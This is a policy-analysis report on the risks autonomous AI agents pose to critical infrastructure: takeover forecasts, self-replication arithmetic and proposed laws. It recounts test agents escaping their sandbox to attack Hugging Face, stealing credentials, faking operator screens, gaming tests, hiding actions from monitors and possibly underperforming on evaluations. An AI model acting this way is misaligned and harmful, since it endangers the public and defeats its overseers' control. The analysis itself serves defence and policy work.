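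Still, the gap could narrow. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model identified one device as important for safety from network traffic alone. Kaspersky's researchers worry that engineers who ask public models to solve problems at their plants are adding to the industrial knowledge in those models. The same knowledge can help defenders. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at an American national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that operators could find weaknesses before an attacker did.

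The need for site-specific knowledge also limits what a cluster gains from its size. What one agent discovers about an office program may be useful at a thousand companies, but a way to damage one treatment plant may be useless at the next, which has different pumps and pipes. This limit doesn't apply to standard equipment that many plants install in the same way, or to a utility's own agents if the company has given them the plant's documents.

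An intruder can disrupt an industrial system without understanding it. Infobae notes that these systems can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. An agent could cause an unintended outage just by exploring a control network. Such an outage would usually be easier to reverse than deliberate damage, because the equipment would still work after a restart.

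Safety systems are an intruder's next obstacle. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, whatever commands the pumps receive. Other safety systems are computers, and the August warning covers some controllers that plants use for safety functions. An intruder who could change both the process and its safety controller might cause an explosion or ruin expensive machines. Changing the process alone would more often cause a shutdown. Keeping process and safety controllers on separate networks, with a physical backup where possible, makes the worst outcomes much less likely.

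The last defence is manual operation, which kept water flowing in Plymouth, but it works only if the staff know that something is wrong. In the attacks on American controllers since March, the FBI found that intruders had changed the data on some operators' screens, and one of Booz Allen's models identified a way to "make the operator screens lie". An operator who trusts a false reading of a tank's level may let the tank run dry even though every manual valve works. A gauge on the tank itself, with no connection to the network, would expose the error.

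Manual operation also needs people. Plymouth's staff could visit two water towers and a handful of pumping stations, but a small town may have only one operator, who cannot work day and night for weeks. Neighbouring towns can lend staff if one town needs help, but they can spare far fewer if attackers have disabled the controls in all of them.

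## Forecasts of agents that spread and survive on their own

Hugging Face ended the July attack by locking the agents out, and Anthropic ended a spying campaign by closing accounts. Neither step would work in the most severe scenario that researchers describe, in which agents run on other people's computers around the world and copy themselves to new ones faster than anyone can remove them. A water company could remove the agents from its own machines, but copies elsewhere might get back in through another weakness, and no single company or government could switch off all of those copies.

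Simpler programs have spread this way for decades. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and a botnet is a group of hijacked computers that obey one controller. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected thousands of machines within a day, about 10% of the computers then on the internet. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect hostile agents, point out that every copy of such a program follows the same instructions, so one patch or one detection rule can stop them all. Agents that change their approach at each step would not have this weakness. None of the agents in the cases so far survived for long on computers they had not been given, so the evidence for this scenario consists of forecasts, tests of separate skills and comparisons with older worms.

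### Weapons built to attack infrastructure

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that armed forces are the most likely source of such agents. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They think one could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent.

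States already attack or threaten electricity, fuel and water systems to pressure their rivals. A small state that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys its government or cuts it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using these agents before testing them properly, which makes a state more likely to lose control of one.

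Dubber and Lazar also explain why losing control of an AI agent would be worse than losing control of a physical weapon. A runaway drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither. An agent that had spread copies of itself across many countries, and kept spare parts of its model in several places, could repair itself whenever defenders removed a piece. They think getting rid of it might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

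The military origin explains why the agents would attack a power station, which many accounts of runaway AI leave unexplained. The agents at Hugging Face could have deleted servers but had no reason to. Unlike a weapon built for retaliation, agents that are trying to survive on other people's computers have a reason to keep the grid running. They need electricity and a working network, and a long blackout would destroy some of their copies.

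The evidence that anyone could build this weapon is weaker. Dubber and Lazar go through seven stages of a cyberattack, from researching the target to doing the damage, and give examples of AI tools that can handle each of the first six. They conclude that the remaining work is mostly combining the tools, but concede that the last stage, in which the agent decides for itself what to do and when, is the weakest link. A list of separate tools is poor evidence that the whole sequence would work. If each of the seven stages succeeded 80% of the time, all seven would succeed in only about 21% of attempts (0.8⁷). This objection has weakened since 2025, because models have completed whole simulated intrusions and OpenAI's test agents have broken into a real company. Neither result shows that agents could survive for months afterwards.

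Some critics expect autonomous agents to be too fragile, since language models still fail in unfamiliar situations. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield because messages follow fixed formats. They also cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread around the world in 2017 even though they could not adapt. Their reply is convincing about spreading but less so about damaging a water plant, which takes knowledge of that particular plant.

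### An estimate of 2028 to 2030

A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs, covers criminals as well as states. The researchers define HACCAs as fully autonomous systems that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. HACCAs would match the abilities of sophisticated criminal groups and possibly intelligence agencies. The campaigns people have run with agents so far fall far short of this definition. The operation against Taiwan's government, for example, lasted four days and got into accounts by trying predictable passwords.

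The researchers expect HACCAs to use five tactics:

- establishing and maintaining infrastructure
- coordination, command and control
- acquiring computing power and money
- evading detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving their capabilities

An operator can do some of this for agents still under his control, such as setting up their servers, although that makes him easier for investigators to trace. Agents that have escaped control would need all five. The researchers therefore think early HACCAs are unlikely to become self-sustaining, but they warn that the change could be hard to foresee. They also describe how agents could cause a catastrophe without escaping or spreading. A state's agents might accidentally disrupt computers connected to another country's nuclear command system, leaving both governments little time to work out what had happened.

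Their estimate that HACCAs could be feasible between 2028 and 2030 is what they call a naive extrapolation of two trends. The length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in hacking. The estimate assumes that these rates continue and that the test tasks resemble what a HACCA would have to do.

How soon a HACCA could arrive depends heavily on d, the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. If models can now complete tasks that take an expert T₀ hours, and a HACCA needs to complete tasks of T hours, the wait is roughly d × log₂(T/T₀). AISI's simulated office intrusion takes an expert 20 hours, and the best model finished it in most of its runs in May 2026. If T₀ is therefore set at 20 hours, and a HACCA needs to manage tasks of 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, the wait is about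 4.6 doubling times.

| Doubling time | Wait from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as the HACCA researchers assumed | 37 months | June 2029 |
| 4.7 months, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 22 months | March 2028 |

The newer trend therefore puts the date more than a year earlier. However, the 500-hour figure is a guess. AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders, whereas a HACCA must by definition be able to attack well-defended networks, and nobody knows how many more doublings that would take.

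### What Amodei and Cotra infer from the July attack

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that the danger could come much sooner. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which he thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay appeared on 12 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), so the period he means is March to September 2027.

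Amodei distinguishes what the agents at Hugging Face could do from what they were willing to do. They attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and some sacrificed their own chances to help the group. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with a similar disposition could have caused a catastrophe. He expects abilities to grow quickly because AI now helps build the next generation of models.

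By the rough calculation above, models would need to double the length of task they can complete about every three and a half months to reach 500-hour tasks by September 2027. That is faster than AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, but not absurdly so, especially as two models have since beaten AISI's trend. Taking over the internet might require far more than a 500-hour task, though.

The assumption about disposition is harder to check. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in an unusual test with the safety filters off, but they were far less likely to do so in the setup that OpenAI's customers use. Developers will keep testing their most capable models with the filters off, though, so an escape from a test could still happen under the conditions Amodei has in mind.

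Amodei uses this forecast to argue that AI companies, including his own, should improve their models more slowly. Slowing down could cost Anthropic a lot of money, which is a reason to doubt that the forecast is only hype. Still, a frightening forecast draws attention to a company's products, and critics have dismissed some earlier warnings from AI companies as hype.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, published her interpretation of it in August. She had expected to find a few agents that had each escaped separately to steal answers. Her findings alarmed her because six months earlier the typical known case had been a single agent that edited a test or looked up the answers. She wrote that, compared with such cases, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

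Cotra predicts that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She does not predict a takeover within six months. If agents did form such a group, they might disable the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its work to the compromised agents. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the agents too, and Cotra thinks this would allow the agents to seize power. Critical infrastructure would be in danger only late in this sequence.

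The 50% figure is a personal impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Part of the jump may come from the size of the test rather than from changes in the models. The earlier agents mostly worked alone, whereas OpenAI ran tens of thousands at once and gave them access to the same software store. Running the same large test with older models would show how much the models themselves had changed.

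In Amodei's forecast, the agents have to capture computers and keep control of them, whereas in Cotra's, the AI company unknowingly keeps paying for the computers they use. Cotra's scenario is easier for the agents, but it also means that a single organisation could switch them off if it found them.

### What the agents would need

Agents would need to work together to survive on the internet, and there is better evidence that they can meet this requirement than any other. OpenAI's test agents formed a cluster of about 1,200 without anyone telling them to.

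To persist for months, agents would also need a lasting goal. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which gave them no obvious reason to stay on the company's servers after their runs ended. A state or a criminal could supply a lasting goal, and people already give agents hostile goals. There is much less evidence that agents would develop such a goal by themselves, and Cotra's scenario depends on another jump in their ambition and deceptiveness.

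Agents must pay for computing power or steal access to it. They have been good at finding stray passwords but bad at paying for things. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could not buy a phone number. Agents came closer to stealing computing power in a further incident at OpenAI in July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents in a separate test found keys that the Hugging Face attackers had left in a shared store, and used them to gain administrator access to a large group of OpenAI's own computers.

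Stolen computers are useful to an agent only if they can run its model. A conventional botnet program is tiny and runs on almost anything, including home routers, but a leading language model needs far more memory and usually specialised chips. Copying a model made up of a trillion one-byte numbers over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours.

Splitting the model among many ordinary machines would avoid the need for one powerful computer, but Dubber and Lazar admit that it would be slow. Suppose the model is spread over 20 machines in different places, and each handover between machines takes a twentieth of a second. Each token would then take a second, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes, even if the calculations took no time. The system could work on many replies at once, so agents could still get a lot done, but each would react slowly to a defender.

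Dubber and Lazar call these problems engineering hurdles that well-resourced states could overcome within a few years. They also suggest that the agents would run the full model only on machines with enough spare computing power and put tiny programs on the rest. This is the most plausible version of the scenario, since a few hundred copies of a model might direct millions of hijacked devices. But defenders would also have fewer copies to find, and if they found them all, only a conventional botnet would be left.

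The evidence is weakest on persistence. Hugging Face locked its intruders out within three days. The agents' message board came back after OpenAI rebuilt its software store, but only because newly started agents created another one. AISI has tested separate skills that self-replication requires, such as renting computers and installing a copy of a model on them. In 2025 models completed many of the simpler tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that those models were not a credible threat in the real world. Stronger models would probably do better on the same tests, but passing each test separately would not show that an agent could complete every step in sequence while people tried to remove it.

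### The case against a takeover

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected security specialists' reactions to Amodei's forecast. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, said that taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so no single weakness would give access to all of it. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

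Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the objection about cost. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but agents need a model and the computing power to run it. If they use a commercial model, the provider can notice them and cut them off. If they use a free one, somebody has to pay for the computing. Lee said that either way, this gives defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over botnets.

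Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukraine in 2025. It contained no ready-made commands and requested them from a language model while it ran. Such a program becomes much less useful to an attacker if the model stops responding.

However, agents can use computing that someone else pays for. Attackers have already used stolen keys to run models at other people's expense, and OpenAI was paying for the computers that its test agents used to attack Hugging Face. The need to pay for computing therefore limits agents only if the company whose computing they misuse notices.

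Dubber and Lazar doubt that defenders would notice an agent spreading. They point to past breaches in which attackers copied hundreds of gigabytes of data without being detected in time, and they expect a careful agent to copy its full model only rarely. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that hostile agents could vary their behaviour and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies now run, but they cite research showing that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

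A simple model of spreading agents shows why this might be true. If each copy creates b new copies a day and defenders remove a fraction r of copies a day, the number of copies after t days is N₀e^((b−r)t), where N₀ is the starting number. If each copy creates a new one every ten days, b is 0.1.

| Average time before defenders remove a copy | Change per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days (r = 0.05) | +5% | The number doubles every two weeks |
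| 10 days (r = 0.1) | None | The number stays the same |
| 8 days (r = 0.125) | −2.5% | The number halves every four weeks |

Defenders can eliminate a population without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. In the last case, a population of 1,000 would still take about nine months to fall to a single copy, and the agents might change their methods in the meantime. The population would last longest where defenders were slowest. The HACCA researchers note that regional utilities and health care providers have struggled to adopt even today's recommended protections, so copies could survive there after large companies had cleaned their networks.

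Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself writes that the same AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. Defenders can also inspect their own machines directly and disconnect them. Better models do not remove these advantages, but they help little in a town that has nobody to do the inspecting.

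Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's sentence about the botnet, but less so of Dubber and Lazar, who set out their steps in some detail. Other sceptics think people have read too much into the July attack. *walter mitty effects in ai incident* summarises their view that it was essentially an ordinary security failure, with a poor sandbox, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Those faults did make the attack possible, but they are common, so agents that need nothing more would have many systems to spread to.

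The sceptics argue convincingly against agents spreading across the entire internet, but their case is weaker against a smaller botnet that survives for months on neglected computers. Most of these sceptics work for companies that profit when customers fear attacks, so their doubts are more persuasive than warnings from the same industry would be.

### How large the losses could be

Agents could cause enormous losses without taking over the internet or surviving for long. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could do "many billions in damage today" by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The worms NotPetya and WannaCry did damage on that scale without AI. Dubber and Lazar put their combined losses at more than $14 billion.

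| Event or forecast | Loss | Compared with the 2017 worms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's outage of November 2026 | About $7 billion | Half |
| WannaCry and NotPetya together, 2017 | More than $14 billion | |
| A catastrophe, as defined in the 2025 expert survey | More than $100 billion | 7 times |
| Amodei's forecast, at its lowest | $200 billion | 14 times |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation and come from different people using different methods. Still, the lowest loss consistent with "hundreds of billions" is roughly fourteen times the combined cost of two of the most damaging worms on record. Agents could do more damage than a worm if they kept coming back and forced the same organisations to stop work repeatedly. They could also choose their targets, while NotPetya spread in a uniform way that defenders could recognise.

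A hijacked computer usually keeps working for its owner, so a botnet can be very large and do its victims little harm until somebody uses it. To cause losses on the scale Amodei suggests, the agents would have to disable many of the machines they had captured. They would then lose the use of those machines and attract the attention of everyone who depended on them.

Financial loss is also a poor guide to physical danger. A botnet of ten million office computers could stop payments and hospital appointments across several countries, and some patients might die. But shutting off the water in a thousand towns would take some knowledge of each water plant, which a large botnet does not provide.

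### What would show that Amodei was wrong

Amodei's forecast is about what agents could be capable of. A year without a takeover would not refute it, because agents might be capable of one but have no reason to try. A single large attack would not prove the forecast right either, since NotPetya caused global disruption without AI agents.

A fair test would give the best models a hostile goal inside a sealed simulation, with their filters off. The simulation would need thousands of varied networks, defended by people with their own AI tools. The testers would also have to define a takeover beforehand, for example as control of a tenth of the computers for 30 days after the defenders start removing the agents. This is a much lower bar than taking over the entire internet. If the best models available in September 2027 tried seriously and came nowhere near this lower bar, the forecast would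 be wrong.

A smaller test could also refute Amodei's forecast. Testers could start a cluster of agents on a few computers, switch those computers off after a week, and check a month later whether any copies were still running elsewhere. Agents that consistently failed could not maintain a persistent botnet, however good they were at breaking in. Success would support the forecast less strongly than failure would count against it, because real defenders might respond better than simulated ones.

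The models might deliberately underperform if they recognised the test, so testers would have to check for this. Companies might also develop AI more slowly before September 2027, as Amodei wants. If they did, weak results would not show whether he had been wrong about the danger or had helped to delay it.

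## Proposed limits on autonomous agents

Governments have proposed limits on agents without waiting for tests like these. Different proposals would restrict what agents can access, whether they can run without a supervisor, whether they can operate undetected on a network, whether a model keeps running after an incident, and how capable a model companies may build. The proposals range in legal force from voluntary advice to a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years.

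### Limits on what agents can reach

On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents.

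The Five Eyes agencies' central advice is that organisations should not give agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026). The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

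Whether an action can be reversed is a useful test because nobody has to predict the agent's mistake. A water company might let an agent change tomorrow's pumping schedule, which staff can change back, but not the chlorine dose in water that is about to reach people's homes. Under the same test, Jason Lemkin's agent could have edited a copy of his database but not the live one.

The advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks is harder to reconcile with what companies are doing. CISA has acknowledged that some already use agents in mission-critical environments, and a company that took the advice literally might have to remove them. The agencies present their caution as necessary only until security practices and standards mature, but that leaves each company to judge when they have matured enough.

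The guidance is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect growing pressure to comply and to keep records of how they reduce the risks. That is sensible, since a company that ignored the warning would struggle to claim after an accident that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

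A company can restrict its own agents but not its supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem and sorts groups of agents by who sets the rules. Australia's industry department commissioned the report from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation.

| Who sets the rules | Illustration | What the company can do by itself |
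|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A water company's maintenance agents | Change or stop every agent |
| Several organisations under an agreement | Power companies' agents trading reserve electricity | Control its own agents and enforce the agreement |
| Nobody in particular | An agent buying pump parts from strangers online | Control or withdraw its own agent |

Some ordinary management practices carry over to agents, such as giving each one only the permissions it needs and letting no single agent both propose and approve an important action. An agent that creates others should generally pass on only part of its authority. Other practices fail because the threat of dismissal does not deter agents, and because agents can act faster than a human supervisor can follow. Reid and colleagues therefore want oversight to rely more on automatic limits, such as the cap on how many pumping stations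 can go offline at once.

Their interviews with companies suggest that most of these problems are still to come. In mid-2026, few organisations were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of the business, and those that let agents deal with the public usually limited them to narrow tasks. The interviews covered only a selection of firms, and the market is changing quickly.

The July attack shows a problem with sorting systems this way. OpenAI controlled every agent in its test, which put the test in the first row of the table, but the agents got onto the open internet by themselves. A company should therefore classify a cluster by what it could reach if its barriers failed, as well as by what it is supposed to reach.

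Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave out failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. Their report is therefore a guide to preventing accidents and is little help against a hacker who directs his own agents.

### A person who can intervene

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

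For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. That excludes much of the AI a utility might use. An agent that watches for dangerous pressure in a water main would probably count, but one that schedules maintenance probably would not, even though it could take every pumping station offline by misreading a date.

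The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Dario Amodei thinks agents could become capable of taking over the internet within a period that ends more than two months before the new date.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a supervisor who watches the agents and can interrupt them may be enough to comply. That could work at a reservoir, which empties slowly, but a group of agents that balances a power grid would also need automatic limits.

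### Finding and cutting off agents

Organisations cannot supervise AI agents they do not know about, and an employee may start one without telling security staff, or a supplier may build one into its software. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make such agents easier to find with the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the bill on 3 September, and Gottheimer's office says it was introduced on 9 September.

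The bill would direct NIST to write standards for four tasks, according to the office's release, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026):

- keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems
- verifying who built and who operates each one
- monitoring agents for hijacking, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits
- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access at any time

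Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for everyone else, including privately owned utilities.

An inventory would help most with agents that a company's own staff or suppliers have installed. It would not list an intruder's agents, but a complete list of legitimate agents would make an unknown one easier to spot. The monitoring standard is more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI, which knew it was running the agents but did not understand what they were doing. But monitoring alone would not have been enough, because staff saw the June message board and let the run continue.

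Several supporters of the bill sell related products. GoDaddy, for example, sells internet domain names. Infoblox sells security based on the domain name system, and it praised the bill for promoting standards that use that system. The standards may still be a good idea, but NIST would have to make sure that small utilities could meet them without buying a particular company's product.

### Shutting down a model

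The AI Kill Switch Act is about stopping a model after something has gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The text on Lieu's website, *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted this draft. It probably did win the bill attention, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls it "the breach behind the bill".

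The bill covers AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million to rent. Its duties would apply to companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which means the largest AI companies and not the utilities that use their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

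Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a suspicious account, and shut the system down altogether. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Any of four things could count as one:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
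- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure

Only the second has a minimum level of harm, so the government would not have to wait for ten deaths if a model had disabled its monitor. However, the wording is broad enough to cover trivial events. An agent that left one misleading entry in a log might count as having concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, and METR's list suggests that small deceptions of this kind are fairly common. CISA would need to explain which ones matter, or it could receive so many reports that it missed the serious ones.

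If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, he could order action in proportion to it. Under the bill, he would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or shut it down. Disabling one capability might mean stopping the model from running commands but still letting it answer questions.

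A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If it defied the order, it could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At $20 million a day, a company that earned the minimum $500 million a year would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

### Why an order would have come too late in July

On 19 July, six days after the attack ended, OpenAI got the alert that led to its discovery. Even if the bill had been law, the report would not have been due until 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended. An emergency order could have stopped further tests, but it would have come too late to stop this attack.

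The bill would require OpenAI to keep the ability to stop its own test agents, which it already had. OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to use that ability when in doubt, and a duty to maintain a shutdown switch would not create one.

The bill might not apply to the attack, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast raises this problem and adds that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released. The use of an unreleased model is less of an obstacle to applying the bill, because some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

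The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers whose owners have not agreed to the test.

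Shutting down a model can also disrupt infrastructure. If 1,000 pumping stations depended on agents that run on the same model, an emergency order would stop all of the agents at once, which would itself be a correlated failure. The bill partly addresses this risk. The Secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the graduated steps include moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But a backup works only if the utility has prepared and tested one, and the bill places no duties on utilities.

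### Banning the most capable systems

In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

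The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" it across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a model that does many office jobs about as well as an ordinary employee might already be covered. The summary also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. If the final text is equally broad, courts may have to decide whether Congress has banned products that companies already sell.

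Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips, a number well within a large AI company's means, would need about a month. The pause would therefore affect nearly every leading developer, but not an attacker who runs an older model.

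The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing the ability to conduct cyberattacks would be difficult without harming defenders, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's developers, as the researchers who reported the PHP flaws showed.

None of the three bills adopts the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to stop developing fully autonomous agents. Sanders and Casar come closest, but their ban depends on a model's capability rather than its autonomy. It might therefore cover a highly capable model that could only answer questions, but would not cover a much less capable one with complete freedom to run its own code.

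### The bills in December 2026

All three bills were still proposals at the start of December. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The superintelligence bill was in committee in both chambers, according to Landes. There were no reports of a vote on the Stop Rogue AI Act. Bills that have not passed by 3 January expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

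The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu will be in the House Democratic leadership, and Moran co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety. But President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, supporters would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

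That favours narrow bills with sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In September, before the election, the Los Angeles Times described the superintelligence bill as unlikely to pass. The other two have a better chance, although Congress may instead put some of their ideas into a larger bill. For example, Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a more general bill to regulate advanced AI, so that it requires more reporting of safety incidents.

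### How the measures would work in four situations

The table shows how each measure would apply to an agent that deletes data by mistake, a test whose agents escape, a hacking campaign that a person directs, and a cluster that copies itself across the internet. Its entries are based on the bills becoming law in their present form and organisations following the guidance.

| Measure | Mistaken deletion | Escaped test | Directed hacking campaign | Self-spreading cluster |
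|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes advice on access | Strong, because the agent cannot reach irreplaceable data | Some help if developers apply it to tests | Mainly protects a victim's own agents from hijacking | Leaves fewer agents to hijack |
| EU oversight duty | Helps only in high-risk systems, if the supervisor is quick | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Helps if the limits are in place beforehand | Monitoring could reveal it early | Helps victims spot unknown agents | Helps where networks adopt the standards |
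| AI Kill Switch Act | None in ordinary cases | Too late in July, and may not apply | Companies can suspend accounts, but not downloaded models | Works only on agents that use a company's servers |
| Superintelligence ban and pause | None, since ordinary models make such mistakes | Could prevent tests of new models | Little, since existing models are enough | Could delay it if other countries join |

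Limiting agents' access is the simplest remedy for the deletions, and it requires no new law. To address agents escaping tests, a rule would require developers to pause a test as soon as its agents left their permitted area, and to keep it paused until staff understood why. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for serious alarms that its staff cannot quickly dismiss, but only as company policy.

Standards that only some organisations follow may do little to contain a self-spreading cluster. Suppose that each copy creates a new one every ten days on average, and that half of the new copies land on networks that follow the Stop Rogue standards. Those networks remove a copy after five days on average, while the others take 40 days. The cluster would eventually grow by about 4% a day, because surviving copies would accumulate on the slower networks. This would happen even though the average removal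 rate across the two groups, 11.25% a day, is higher than the 10% rate at which copies reproduce.

Even if the better-protected networks blocked every copy instantly, the number of copies elsewhere would still double about every four weeks. Unless the slower networks improved, more than three-quarters of the attempts would have to hit better-protected networks for the cluster to shrink. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness of voluntary standards. The organisations least likely to adopt such standards are often the ones where an intruder could stay longest.

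### Would criminals obey?

Criminals already break laws against hacking, so they will not obey a new law that requires them to register an agent. This objection applies less to rules for the companies that supply an attacker's model or run his target. A company that hosts a model can close an attacker's account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, and a utility that removes an exposed login denies him an easy way in whether or not he obeys the law.

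The objection becomes stronger as free models improve, because attackers such as BOSSAI's operator will depend less on companies that can refuse them. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this, since a company cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.

### Defenders need fast agents too

If a defender's agents must wait for a person at every step, attackers who use a program as fast as ARTEX may finish first. The Five Eyes advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks could make this worse, since an agent that protects a critical system needs some access to it. A shutdown order could also take away the model defenders are using to investigate.

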